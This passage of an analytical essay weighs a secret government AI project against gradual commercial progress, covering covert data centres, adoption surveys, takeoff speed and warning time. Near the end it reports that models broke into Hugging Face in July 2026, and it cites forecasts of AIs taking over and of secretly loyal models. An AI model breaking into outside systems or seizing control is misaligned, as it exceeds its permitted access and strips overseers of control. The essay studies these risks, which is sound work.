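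A complete takeover would also end the companies' income. At second-quarter rates, maintaining OpenAI's spending and replacing Anthropic's revenue would cost about $122 billion a year, the same share of economic output as the Manhattan Project at its peak. Part of OpenAI's spending is in shares rather than cash, so the actual cost would be somewhat lower, unless staff had to be compensated for shares that lost value in the takeover.

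A government could take over a laboratory's chips more easily than its staff. Aschenbrenner expects researchers to accept extreme vetting, constant monitoring and less freedom to leave. Physicists accepted similar conditions during the Second World War, but many AI researchers are wealthy enough to stop working, and some are citizens of other countries. If half of the laboratory's best people left in the first month, the government would lose much of its ability to use the compute it had taken over.

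Governments can get much of what they want without taking over AI companies. In June 2026, Anthropic disabled Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for all users after the US government issued an export-control order, then restored them around the start of July after adding safeguards. OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 at the government's request, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Returns To The Ring As Anthropic’s Cheaper AI Raises The Stakes*. These episodes partly support Aschenbrenner's forecast that national security officials would get involved. They also weaken his claim that a government project is the only plausible response, because the companies kept their staff, chips and, eventually, customers.

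The quietest way for a secret project to take over computing power is for a company to move its own chips from serving customers to internal research. Companies that withhold their best models have already moved partly in this direction. If a laboratory moves 5% of the chips still serving customers each month, it will have moved 46% of them after a year without any sudden change for customers to notice. It can hide even this gradual shift if it is adding new data centres at the same time.

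### Detecting a covert data centre

A large data centre needs a large power supply, and it needs a lot of cooling equipment because chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat. The power supply and cooling equipment are both hard to hide. Epoch AI already estimates the capacity of known sites from building permits, company announcements and satellite images of their cooling equipment.

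*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) examines ten ways to find unauthorised data centres or training runs. Five don't need the suspected country's permission: satellites and other remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs records, and financial intelligence. The rest require inspections or special features in the chips. Each method has weaknesses that a government could exploit, so an investigator would want to combine several.

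Suppose each of the five has a 30% chance of exposing a secret site in a given year. If they work independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. In practice they won't be fully independent, because a project disguised as an ordinary cloud data centre has an innocent explanation for its power use, chip orders and payments all at once.

Whether a project could stay secret depends mostly on its size. Nobody could secretly buy chips equivalent to 27 million H100s, because that is most of what Berg and Ho expected the whole country to have, and every other buyer would notice the shortage. But a project one hundredth of that size would need only 74 megawatts, which is ordinary for a data centre. On Berg and Ho's assumptions, it could carry out 2 × 10²⁷ calculations in 100 days, five times as many as Grok 3 needed. A government could therefore hide a project that would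 have led the world in 2025, but by the end of 2027 its largest training run would be far smaller than those its open competitors could carry out.

Satellite images also can't show what the chips in a known data centre are doing, so a secret project would be easier to hide if it took over an existing site. The best evidence of such a project would come from employees, and perhaps from noticing that researchers had gone missing from their usual jobs. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing papers on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that this suggested secret work on a weapon. AI companies already publish much less than they used to, so a similar drop in publications would be weaker evidence today. A few hundred well-known researchers all changing jobs at once would be harder to overlook.

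### Could better algorithms make a small project enough?

The best reply to these figures is that superintelligence may need much less compute than today's methods suggest. Algorithms have been getting about three times as efficient each year. In AXRP's *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI* (2024), Sevilla, who directs Epoch AI, cites the researcher Andrej Karpathy, who trained an equivalent of GPT-2 for about $700 in 2024. Karpathy estimated that the original had cost around $100,000 in 2019.

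If efficiency improves threefold each year, a task that takes 2 × 10²⁹ calculations at first would take 2 × 10²⁷ after about four years. A project could then do in a 74-megawatt data centre what had once required a national effort. A secret discovery that cut the calculations needed a hundredfold would have the same effect immediately, and Byrnes expects the right method to need far less compute than that. Globes similarly writes in its Hebrew article *השקעה מאנבידיה ומועד השקה* that if SSI succeeds, models will become more efficient and size will be less of an advantage.

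Ordinary progress in algorithms doesn't help a small project catch up, though, because the large ones benefit too. A developer with a hundred times as much compute can use the same improvements and keep its hundredfold advantage. Karpathy could train GPT-2 cheaply five years after OpenAI released it, but by then OpenAI was selling GPT-4.

A small project needs a discovery that the large developers don't have and can't quickly copy. The discovery must also work without a large cluster. Cunningham and colleagues found evidence that recent algorithmic gains have been greater for the largest models, which suggests that small projects are less likely to meet this second requirement. But their evidence concerns improvements to existing methods and may have little bearing on a completely new one.

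If AI does more of the research, the large developers are also likely to find such a method first, as in Byrnes's scenario. Secret state projects face this difficulty as much as start-ups do. I therefore think a breakthrough is the most credible route to a separate project, but it would probably happen inside a company that already sells AI. Sutskever's team is the most obvious potential exception.

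More predictably, better algorithms also force monitors to look for smaller sites, because each level of ability requires less compute. An inspector who can reliably find any data centre above 500 megawatts would catch the project Berg and Ho describe, but after three years of threefold improvements the same training run would need only about 270 megawatts, even if chips did not improve.

### Where the nuclear analogy holds and where it fails

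AI is now often compared to nuclear weapons, and Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, thinks this has become the dominant analogy. Chris Wright, the US energy secretary, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025.

The comparison fits government behaviour fairly well. Aschenbrenner notes that the American government at first gave Enrico Fermi, who later built the first reactor, only $6,000, or about $135,000 today. The British government concluded in March 1941 that a bomb was inevitable, but American officials ignored its report for months before beginning a full-scale effort that December. The slow start of public AI programmes is therefore weak evidence that governments will stay out.

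Both technologies also depend on large industrial sites. The Manhattan Project needed huge plants to produce enough uranium and plutonium, and its managers used a priority rating to get materials ahead of other wartime customers. An AI project would need large supplies of chips and electricity, and the government could use the Defense Production Act to give it similar priority. If better algorithms removed the need for such sites, this part of the comparison would fail.

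Gibbons finds the nuclear analogy useful for thinking about who is in control. An American president can order a nuclear attack without anyone else's agreement, and the heads of a few AI companies can release systems that might eventually harm millions of people. She thinks giving individuals so much responsibility poses the same danger in both cases. But she quotes experts who point out that nothing about nuclear weapons is equivalent to releasing a powerful, general-purpose technology to the public.

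That difference matters most for whether a separate project is likely. Like the Paris Gun, the atomic bomb had no half-finished version that customers would buy, so only a government could fund it. Today's language models, by contrast, earn billions of dollars every month. In most of Aschenbrenner's own examples, technology moved from military to civilian use. Boeing built the B-29 bomber for the air force, at greater cost than the Manhattan Project, and later used what it had learned from its bombers to build the 707 airliner. With AI, companies built the civilian product first, and a government that wants a military version has to go to them.

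A secret AI project would also need much better security from the beginning than the Manhattan Project had. Soviet spies stole designs for the bomb, but the Soviet Union still needed until 1949 to build the plants and produce the plutonium. By contrast, a thief who copies a finished AI model can run it as soon as he has enough chips.

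## How would AI spread through the economy in each case?

If superintelligence came at the end of a long line of products, each product would change the economy before the next one arrived, whereas a secret project might hardly change most people's working lives until it was nearly finished. One of the clearest differences between the two views is therefore how output, jobs and prices would change before superintelligence.

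### The economy before superintelligence

In Christiano's version of the gradual view, AI raises economic growth to something like 50% a year and then, probably years later, a more powerful AI raises it to 100%. Growth that fast would be obvious to everyone. Many people would have lost or changed their jobs, because much of the extra output would come from AI doing work that people do now. Legal advice, software and other things that AI can produce would become far cheaper. Electricity, chips and land could become more expensive, since demand would grow faster than supply.

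In the separate-project view, the economy could look nearly normal until late in the project. If public AI raised world growth from 3% to 4% a year, output would double in 18 years instead of 23, and a project could build superintelligence in a fraction of that time. Some occupations might shrink, and the project's orders might raise the price of chips, but observers couldn't detect the project from output figures alone.

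The economy could also look nearly normal without a secret project. AI might improve smoothly, with the best models on sale, while firms, hospitals and courts take decades to make full use of them. Modest growth figures therefore wouldn't show whether adoption was slow or a project was keeping better models secret. To find out, someone would have to compare the best models in existence with the ones on sale.

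### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for slow adoption in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI to electricity and expect its effects to be profound but to take a long time. They separate invention, application and adoption. Invention produces new methods and abilities, such as large language models. Application turns them into products, such as a code editor with AI built in. Adoption is what people and organisations then do with the products. Narayanan's slides of the same title divide adoption into early use, when individuals start making simple apps, and a later stage, when people adapt to the technology more fully.

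Each step can take years, for different reasons. Suppose a model can read medical scans as accurately as a specialist. A company must still build a product that works with hospitals' records, regulators must approve it, doctors must learn when to trust it, and hospitals and insurers must agree on who is responsible for its mistakes. A better model does little to speed up the last two steps.

Narayanan compares the spread of AI to the electrification of factories. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that drove all the machines through shafts and belts. Owners who simply replaced the engine with an electric motor gained little. The large gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory floor around the flow of work, a change that took decades.

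*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) argues that people who see rapid adoption are confusing access with use. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, but a year later it apparently had only 200 million. Almost a year after OpenAI added reasoning models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of its users tried one on any given day. In surveys of American doctors, the share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% in 2023 to about 12% in 2024.

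Developers can remove some of these barriers quickly. With GPT-5, OpenAI made ChatGPT decide automatically when to reason at length, and use of reasoning rose dramatically without users having to learn anything. But a developer can't redesign a hospital or a court from outside. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the enormous cost of not modernising it. They also think AI often speeds up tasks that weren't causing the delay, since earlier software had already made them fast. In legal services, competitors may all use AI to work faster, so none gains an advantage.

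Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to be slow even if its capabilities keep rising quickly, because an AI that improves its own design can't remove obstacles outside itself. A record benchmark score is therefore not evidence against their view, and they didn't treat GPT-5's disappointing launch as support for it. But they accept that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. One critique, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, grants that the effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI a continuation of past technologies.

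### AI that can do a whole job

A firm can hire an accountant without changing much about how it works. The accountant uses the existing software, takes instructions by email and asks a colleague when something is unclear. An AI that could do all this would fit into the firm in much the same way. An AI that can do only some of the accountant's tasks is harder to adopt, because somebody has to work out which tasks it can do, hand them over and check the results.

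Suppose the accountant works 40 hours a week and an AI can do 80% of her tasks. She still spends 8 hours on the rest, and perhaps 16 hours handing over work and checking it, so the AI saves 16 hours. An AI that does the whole job reliably saves all 40. Automating the last fifth of the tasks therefore saves another 24 hours, more than automating the first four-fifths.

Aschenbrenner made a version of this argument in *Situational Awareness*. He expected AI that could work as a "drop-in remote worker" to arrive while firms were still struggling to integrate earlier models, so AI's economic value might jump even though its abilities had improved smoothly. If he is right, slow adoption of today's models is weak evidence of how quickly firms would adopt such a worker.

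His argument works best for jobs that people do at a computer without a licence, such as programming or bookkeeping. A hospital can't let an AI prescribe drugs merely because it would prescribe them well. Firms also trust new employees partly because of references, contracts and the employees' wish to keep their jobs. They have no such reasons to trust an AI, so they may keep paying for those 16 hours of checking long after it stops being necessary. New companies could use AI workers from the start, but they would still need time to win customers from established ones.

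### Broad automation or research first

The leaders of several AI companies expect AI to benefit the world mostly through scientific research. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued against this in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D*, a commentary, describes the view they reject as an "intelligence explosion followed by an industrial explosion".

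American labour productivity, or output per hour of work, grew by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022. Erdil and Barnett attribute roughly 0.4 percentage points of this, or a fifth, to private and public research and development. They attribute about half to giving workers more equipment, and much of the rest to better management, learning on the job and the spread of knowledge.

They also compare the effects of adding more labour and more research. An extra 1% of labour raises output by about 0.6%, probably around five times the effect of an extra 1% of research. On these figures, doubling labour would raise output by 52%, compared with 9% for doubling research.

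Research may also be harder to automate than it looks. Erdil and Barnett judged that abstract reasoning alone was enough for only six of 14 tasks that medical scientists do. The others included handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples and directing studies. By the time AI could do all of these, it could do most other jobs too. Erdil and Barnett therefore hold a strong form of the gradual view and expect several disruptive waves of automation, visible to almost everyone, before growth becomes explosive.

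But the same figures favour research if AI labour is scarce. Erdil and Barnett say that the United States spends about 20 times as much on ordinary labour as on research labour. If ordinary labour has five times the effect on output, an extra dollar of research labour adds roughly four times as much output as an extra dollar of ordinary labour. Research could therefore be the more valuable use of chips while they are in short supply. Erdil and Barnett answer that most of the benefit of research goes to people other than the company that paid for it, so companies have less reason to use AI for research.

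A company that automates AI research keeps more of the benefit than most companies that automate other work. *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else*, a 2025 post, argues that every serious laboratory is trying to automate AI research and has little reason to automate other jobs except to raise or earn money. It expects a year or two in which public models could do much more in other fields than anyone has got them to do. Developers would then automate that work quickly, so teachers and novelists would see a more abrupt change than AI researchers had.

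The evidence from 2026 fits this order of events. In August, when Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development, fewer than a quarter of American firms had used AI for anything in the previous two weeks. The two figures measure different things, but AI was clearly used more deeply at Anthropic than in most firms. Erdil and Barnett could still be right about where most of the value lies. They doubt that automated research alone would speed up AI much, because it also needs experiments. Developers who want more chips for those experiments have to earn the money to pay for them.

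### How many firms use AI

The US Census Bureau runs the largest regular survey of AI use by American firms. The bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release* (2026) describes a sample of about 1.2 million businesses, split into six groups. Each group answers once every 12 weeks, so new results come out every two weeks.

The U.S. Census Bureau originally asked whether a business had used AI in "producing goods or services". In November 2025 it changed this to "any of its business functions", which includes tasks such as drafting emails. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) reports that about 12% of firms with at least 250 employees said yes in September 2025 and about 30% in February 2026. Because the question changed between those dates, the increase does not by itself show that adoption jumped.

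Since then, use has risen steadily. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which tabulates the bureau's results and is published by the healthcare consultancy Kent Applied, shows the share of all firms using AI rising from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026. An executive order then required the bureau to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". The next two results were 24.2% and 25.0%, so the change apparently made little difference.

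If adoption followed the same kind of S-shaped curve as benchmark scores, half of American firms would be using AI by about the end of 2028 and 90% by 2033. This projection rests on less than a year of data, which can't establish the shape of the curve. On this projection, if developers produced two new generations of models a year, they would produce about 13 before 90% of firms used AI in a typical fortnight.

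Large firms are well ahead of small ones in using AI. Willison's averages for October 2026 show that 41% of firms with at least 250 employees use it, compared with 21% of those with five to nine. Industries differ even more. In May, 39.7% of firms in the information sector used AI, compared with around 14% in retail, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

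Other surveys give much higher figures for overall use. The Census Bureau normally counts a shop with three employees as heavily as a bank with 50,000, but *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a working paper based on the same survey, also weights firms by number of employees. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares the bureau's results with a survey of individuals, who may use AI at work even if their employer hasn't adopted it. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) presents the consultancy McKinsey's annual survey, in which about a third of respondents worked for organisations with revenue of at least $1 billion.

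| Source | Who answered | What counts as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kent Applied, from Census data to 4 October 2026 | US businesses with employees | AI in any business function in the past two weeks | 24.6% |
| *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, November 2025 to January 2026 | The same survey, weighted by employment | AI in any business function | 32% |
| Allen, November 2025 | US individuals | Generative AI for work | 41% |
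| Yotzov and colleagues | Nearly 6,000 executives in four countries | The firm actively uses AI | 69% |
| Tinkoff and colleagues, May to June 2026 | 1,719 people at all levels of their organisations | Regular use in at least one function | Nearly 90% |

These figures are compatible, because a firm can use AI without using it much. In the Census working paper, 57% of the firms that used AI did so in three or fewer business functions. Executives in the four-country survey used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that, among surveyed small businesses that had taken part in a Goldman Sachs training programme, 86% used AI but only 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations. These findings support Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between access and use.

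### Effects on productivity and jobs

In McKinsey's survey, 80% of respondents said that AI had made them more productive, but only 37% said it had added anything to their organisation's operating profit. That 37% hadn't changed in a year, even though the share of large organisations using AI agents beyond the trial stage had risen from 27% to 40%. But profit is an imperfect measure of what AI contributes. If all firms in an industry use AI to cut costs and competition forces them to lower prices, customers gain and profits stay the same.

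Nine in ten of the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues said that AI had had no effect on productivity or employment at their firms over the previous three years. They expected it to raise output by an average of 0.8% over the next three, or less than 0.3% a year, which is far too little for output to double in four years, as Christiano forecasts. But his forecast concerns the years just before superintelligence, so slow growth in 2026 is evidence against it only if superintelligence is close.

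Software shows where some of the gains disappear. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, combined records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, with data on their use of AI tools. They compared developers before and after they adopted a tool with similar developers who hadn't adopted it, a method called a matched event study. Tools that complete a programmer's code raised commits, which are saved sets of changes to a program, by 40%. The total gain was 140% with interactive coding agents and 180% with autonomous agents.

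Developers were writing far more code, but MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) reports that releases of finished software rose by only 30%. In four large app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found moderately more new apps but no increase in total use.

Demirer and colleagues attribute this to human work that AI hasn't sped up. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort is 0.25, far below 1, which separates easy from difficult substitution in models of AI research. If coding and the human work around it count equally towards finished software, then at this elasticity a 180% increase in coding raises output by 24%, and even unlimited coding would raise it by only 26%. A much larger gain would require AI to take over the rest of the job, such as deciding what to build and checking that it works. The study therefore supports Narayanan and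 Kapoor's account of today's tools, but it can't show how quickly firms would adopt an AI that did the whole job.

AI has led to few job cuts so far. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, only 2% of firms reported that it had reduced their employment. Reductions were more common among firms that used AI in many functions and had invested more in changing their operations, so job cuts may become more common as adoption deepens. Managers have overestimated how soon cuts would come. In 2025, 32% of McKinsey's respondents expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce within a year, about twice the share who reported a reduction a year later. The share expecting cuts has since risen to 39%.

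Young workers may already be losing out to AI. The Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used payroll records to compare employment in occupations more and less exposed to AI. Their August 2026 update, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, put the employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs 19% below that of their peers. A firm can contribute to this gap just by hiring fewer beginners, without dismissing anyone or reporting in a survey that AI has cut its workforce. Higher interest rates and a slump in technology hiring could explain part of the gap. But the first version of the study, in 2025, still found a gap after accounting for changes that affected a whole firm, so these factors are less likely to explain all of it.

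### Open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, so anyone with enough computing power can run and adapt it. Competing cloud companies can offer the same model, which pushes its price down towards the cost of running it. A hospital can use it on its own computers without sending patients' records to an AI company. Once people have downloaded copies, the developer can't withdraw the model the way Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 for a few weeks in June 2026. Users with their own copies can also remove the model's safeguards, and the developer can't put them back.

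Estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones vary widely. Epoch AI put the gap at about a year in 2024, and in 2025 it used the ECI to estimate an average gap of about three months. The gap in scores was still wide in September 2026. Artificial Analysis lists a score of 58 for Claude Opus 5.5 on its Intelligence Index, which also combines many benchmarks. Xiaomi claimed 46.3 for MiMo-V2.6-Pro, which SiliconANGLE's launch report presents as ahead of other open-weight models. To convert that gap into months, one would need to know when a closed model first reached 46.3 on the same version of the index. Open-weight models may also do better on benchmarks than in ordinary use if their developers trained them with the benchmarks in mind.

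Open-weight models limit how far ahead of the public a company can get by withholding its best system. If they trail the best internal models by six months, the company's lead is at most six months, even if it never releases another model. The limit disappears if the developers of open-weight models also stop releasing them, which they might do for the same safety and competitive reasons.

Withholding the internal model could also lengthen the lag, because the developers of open-weight models couldn't learn from its answers or use it to speed up their own research. If they start six months behind a company that then progresses twice as fast as they do, a year later they will need another 18 months to reach what the company already has.

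Most firms wouldn't notice at first if AI developers kept their best models to themselves. A company that uses AI for marketing and a little programming still has plenty to gain from the models already on sale, so output could keep rising for years as firms used them more. The economy would lose much more if the withheld model was the first that could do whole jobs, because firms would still need people to hand work to the AI and check it. Even if the developer sold what the model produced, as some insiders have suggested, the benefits would spread only as fast as one company could enter each new market.

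## How fast would takeoff be in each case?

Firms can take decades to reorganise around a new technology, so the length of takeoff matters a great deal. People who expect gradual progress may still expect a short takeoff. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) says Christiano has long believed that AI would take off relatively gradually. Yet in September 2026 he warned of a "meaningful risk" that people would irreversibly lose control of AI "in the very near term". By November, thezvi's *Quickly, There’s No Time* reports, he was predicting that progress would soon be very rapid and that AIs might take over within 6 to 12 months.

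These warnings are compatible with smooth progress in capability, but they fit poorly with a slow takeoff as defined by Christiano's output-doubling test. If AIs took over in 2027, world output would not have doubled in the preceding four years, so the takeoff would not count as slow even if capability had never jumped.

### How months of lead become years of progress

The public may see a much more abrupt change than the developer does. Suppose a company always uses its models internally for six months before comparable ones go on sale. The gap between the two is:

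gap in years of old-pace progress = lead in years × pace relative to the old pace

The company is half a year of progress ahead of the public at the old pace, one year ahead at twice that pace, and five years ahead at ten times that pace. The record ECI score has been rising by about 15 points a year, so five years of progress would be about 75 points, compared with the 41 points between GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra.

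The five-year figure is right only if the company kept up the tenfold pace for the whole six months. The table shows a smoother case, in which the pace rises by about 14% a month for a year and a half and then levels off.

| Months since the pace began to rise | Pace relative to the old pace | Gap with a six-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 years |
| 6 | 2.2 | 0.75 years |
| 12 | 4.6 | 1.6 years |
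| 18 | 10 | 3.5 years |
| 24 | 10 | 5 years |

Progress inside the company is continuous. But if the company releases a model every six months, customers get that progress in jumps equal to 0.75, 1.6, 3.5 and then 5 years at the old pace. The last jump would look like a breakthrough to anyone who had seen only the products.

The calculation assumes that the lead stays the same in calendar time. A company might shorten it by using AI to speed up safety tests and releasing models sooner. If progress were ten times faster, the lead would have to fall to 18 days to keep the gap at half a year of progress at the old pace. Fears about safety could instead make the lead longer.

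It also assumes that no rival speeds up as much and sells comparable models sooner. If such a rival were only one month behind and sold its models immediately, the public would trail the leader by ten months of old-pace progress instead of five years. If every rival stayed at the old pace and the leader stopped releasing models, the gap would grow by nine years every year. The known gap in 2026 was only about three months of progress, between Anthropic's Model 4 and a public model.

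### Estimates of the length of takeoff

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of AI taking over all AI research. The authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks. They use the growth formula in which better software provides more AI researchers, and average estimates from three areas of AI research to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. The calculation then goes as follows:

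- Each doubling of software quality makes progress 2^(1.40 − 1.01), or about 1.31, times as fast.
- The next doubling therefore takes about 76% as long.
- Reaching a tenfold pace takes log₂(10) ÷ 0.39, or about 8.5, doublings.
- If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, which is roughly the recent rate for training efficiency, nine doublings take about 17 months.

The acceleration would be modest at first. On these figures, the first year would bring about 1.4 years of software progress at today's pace, and the next five months another 1.8. Less than two months later, the formula gives infinite progress, so it must break down soon after progress reaches the tenfold pace.

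The result also depends heavily on λ, and 1.40 is well above the maximum of 1 that Whitfill and Wu assumed. Halving both λ and β would leave the returns to research unchanged, but reaching a tenfold pace would take about 32 months. In two of the three research areas, the 90% range for the returns to research extends below 1, where progress would slow down.

However, the calculation leaves out any immediate gain from having far more researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10¹³ tokens a day, and that a model uses about 500,000 tokens to do a researcher's daily work. That would be enough for 20 million AI researchers, compared with the thousands that frontier companies employ, if expert-level AI takes no more compute to run than today's models. Even if most of the new researchers had to wait for compute, progress might speed up as soon as they started work.

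Davidson and Houlden estimated about a 60% chance that an intelligence explosion driven by software would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than a year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. They based their estimate of how far software could improve partly on interviews about possible gains beyond the efficiency of the human brain. In reply to a reader, one of them agreed that the true uncertainty about these limits was much wider than their model allowed, and that a wider range would make very dramatic explosions more likely. Davidson is also one of Chan's co-authors, so this estimate isn't independent of Chan's.

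Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, argues that growth to infinity in a finite time is harder to achieve than such models suggest. Much depends on the generation time, which is the time taken by one trip round the feedback loop. Suppose a laboratory produces a new generation every six months, and successive generations improve its software by factors of 2, 4, 8 and 16. Progress keeps accelerating, and after two years the software is 1,024 times better. But the improvement would not become infinite by any particular date unless the generations also kept getting shorter.

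*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, describes a faster takeoff, in which AI reaches human level in mid-2027 and superintelligence by early 2028. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of the co-authors, suggests treating the scenario as roughly 80th percentile for speed, because several team members expected slower progress.

Their forecasts have since moved later, then earlier. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median date for it from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI able to replace all of a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027,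 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028. If both happened, they would be less than a year apart.

METR's report on Anthropic was their biggest reason for the change. Lifland and colleagues calculate that, if METR is right about how much AI has sped up Anthropic's work, the acceleration is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo had given such rapid progress about a 4% chance, according to thezvi, who thinks there is a slightly less than even chance that AI able to replace all human researchers will arrive in 2027. Informed people can evidently change their forecasts by years within a few months, so a plan that works only if takeoff starts in 2027 would be as risky as one that assumes it won't.

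An earlier takeoff isn't necessarily faster. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) treats METR's findings as strong evidence that AI will soon automate all AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating with a fixed supply of compute.

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks the fast forecasts rely too much on benchmark tasks, which are tidier than real work. He looked at the length of real research tasks at OpenAI that AI could complete 80% of the time. Between June and October 2026, that length grew far more slowly than *AI 2027* or METR's trend would predict. He used little or no data from Anthropic, which had published less, so his findings don't directly contradict METR's. If messy tasks hold AI back, takeoff will start later, but it could still be fast once AI can do them.

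The panel that the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed in April and May 2026 gives much later dates. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that, if AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster, someone with an unusually good record of predictions, expects it in 2047. The panel uses a demanding definition of AGI, under which AI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. These dates don't measure takeoff speed, since a panel member could expect AGI in 2050 and superintelligence three months later. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

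### How much warning people would get

If the public gets an AI six months after its developer does, six months of takeoff may have passed before most people can see what the AI does. The table subtracts two possible lengths of this delay from three estimates of how long takeoff would last. The estimates use different start and end points.

| Estimate | Start and end | Length | Left after a 6-month lead | Left after a 12-month lead |
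|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's 2023 model, median | From AI that can do 20% of cognitive work to AI that can do all of it | 36 months | 30 months | 24 months |
| Chan and colleagues | From full automation of AI research to a tenfold pace | 17 months | 11 months | 5 months |
| *AI 2027* | From human level to superintelligence | About 8 months | 2 months | None |

Outside assessments can restore some of this time. METR's assessment covered models that no customer had used, and METR published its conclusions a week after finishing the work. A separate project that let no outsiders in would give people no such warning unless somebody leaked information.

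A few months are enough to respond to some threats but not others. Chan and colleagues think that defenders against cyberattacks might keep pace with attackers, because both can work at the speed of AI. In biology, AI might speed up the design of viruses and vaccines equally, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture, distribute and administer a vaccine.

As Rodriguez points out in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, each faster generation would also leave developers less time to verify that a model is safe before it helps to build the next. If a safety assessment takes three months and a new model arrives every six weeks, the assessed model will be two generations behind when the assessment ends.

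*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* reconstructs the reasoning behind OpenAI's early strategy. It argues that a month during takeoff is worth more than a month before it, because researchers can study very powerful systems directly and use each generation to help make the next one safe. This works best if successive generations are close in ability. The post also argues that releasing models can be safer than withholding them, because people then adapt in smaller steps.

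### One project or several

Rapid progress could concentrate power even if several companies stayed in the race. If progress became ten times faster, a company three months behind the leader would be behind by what used to be two and a half years of progress. Chan and colleagues argue that checks on power work only while no actor can vastly out-think the others. Even a short lead could therefore undermine those checks if progress were fast enough.

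Some people want to merge the leading Western AGI efforts into a single project. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers how this would affect competition, security and the distribution of power. A merger would end the race between Western companies, which might otherwise neglect safety to stay ahead. But teams inside one project can race too, and regulation could reduce the pressure on separate companies. Competition also gives companies a reason to scrutinise one another's systems and publish safety research.

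The effect on China is harder to predict. By pooling the West's chips, a single project might get far enough ahead of China to slow down when AI became dangerous. But China might respond by merging its own projects, or by blockading Taiwan to delay the American one. If politicians had justified the merger as a way to beat China, they would also find it hard to stop the project when AI became dangerous.

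A single project would have fewer security systems that could fail, and the government would probably help to protect it. But the project would also be a more valuable target. If it grew much larger than the companies it replaced, spies would have more employees and buildings to exploit.

The strongest objection to a single project is that it could concentrate power. Competition forces companies to sell good models, but a single project could keep its best ones to itself indefinitely. If it had an 18-month lead and progress were ten times faster than before, it would be ahead of everyone else by what used to be 15 years of progress. There would also be fewer independent experts who could discover, for example, that someone had made a model secretly loyal to themselves.

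A government could require the project to license its models to many companies and could limit what the project was allowed to do. But Forethought notes that these policies would be easier to reverse than the commercial pressure on companies to sell. It tentatively concludes that a merger would probably do more harm than good, but stresses that nobody should be confident either way.

Keeping several projects wouldn't be enough to spread power widely. According to Astral Codex Ten, even if developers in *AI 2027* succeed in making superintelligence do what they want, by default power ends up with a few dozen technology executives and members of the US government. Ordinary people would have more influence only if they could use systems close to the best ones, or if governments could make the companies share control.

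### Whether people used the time they had in 2026

Gradual progress helps people prepare only if they act on what they see. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks. It also kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

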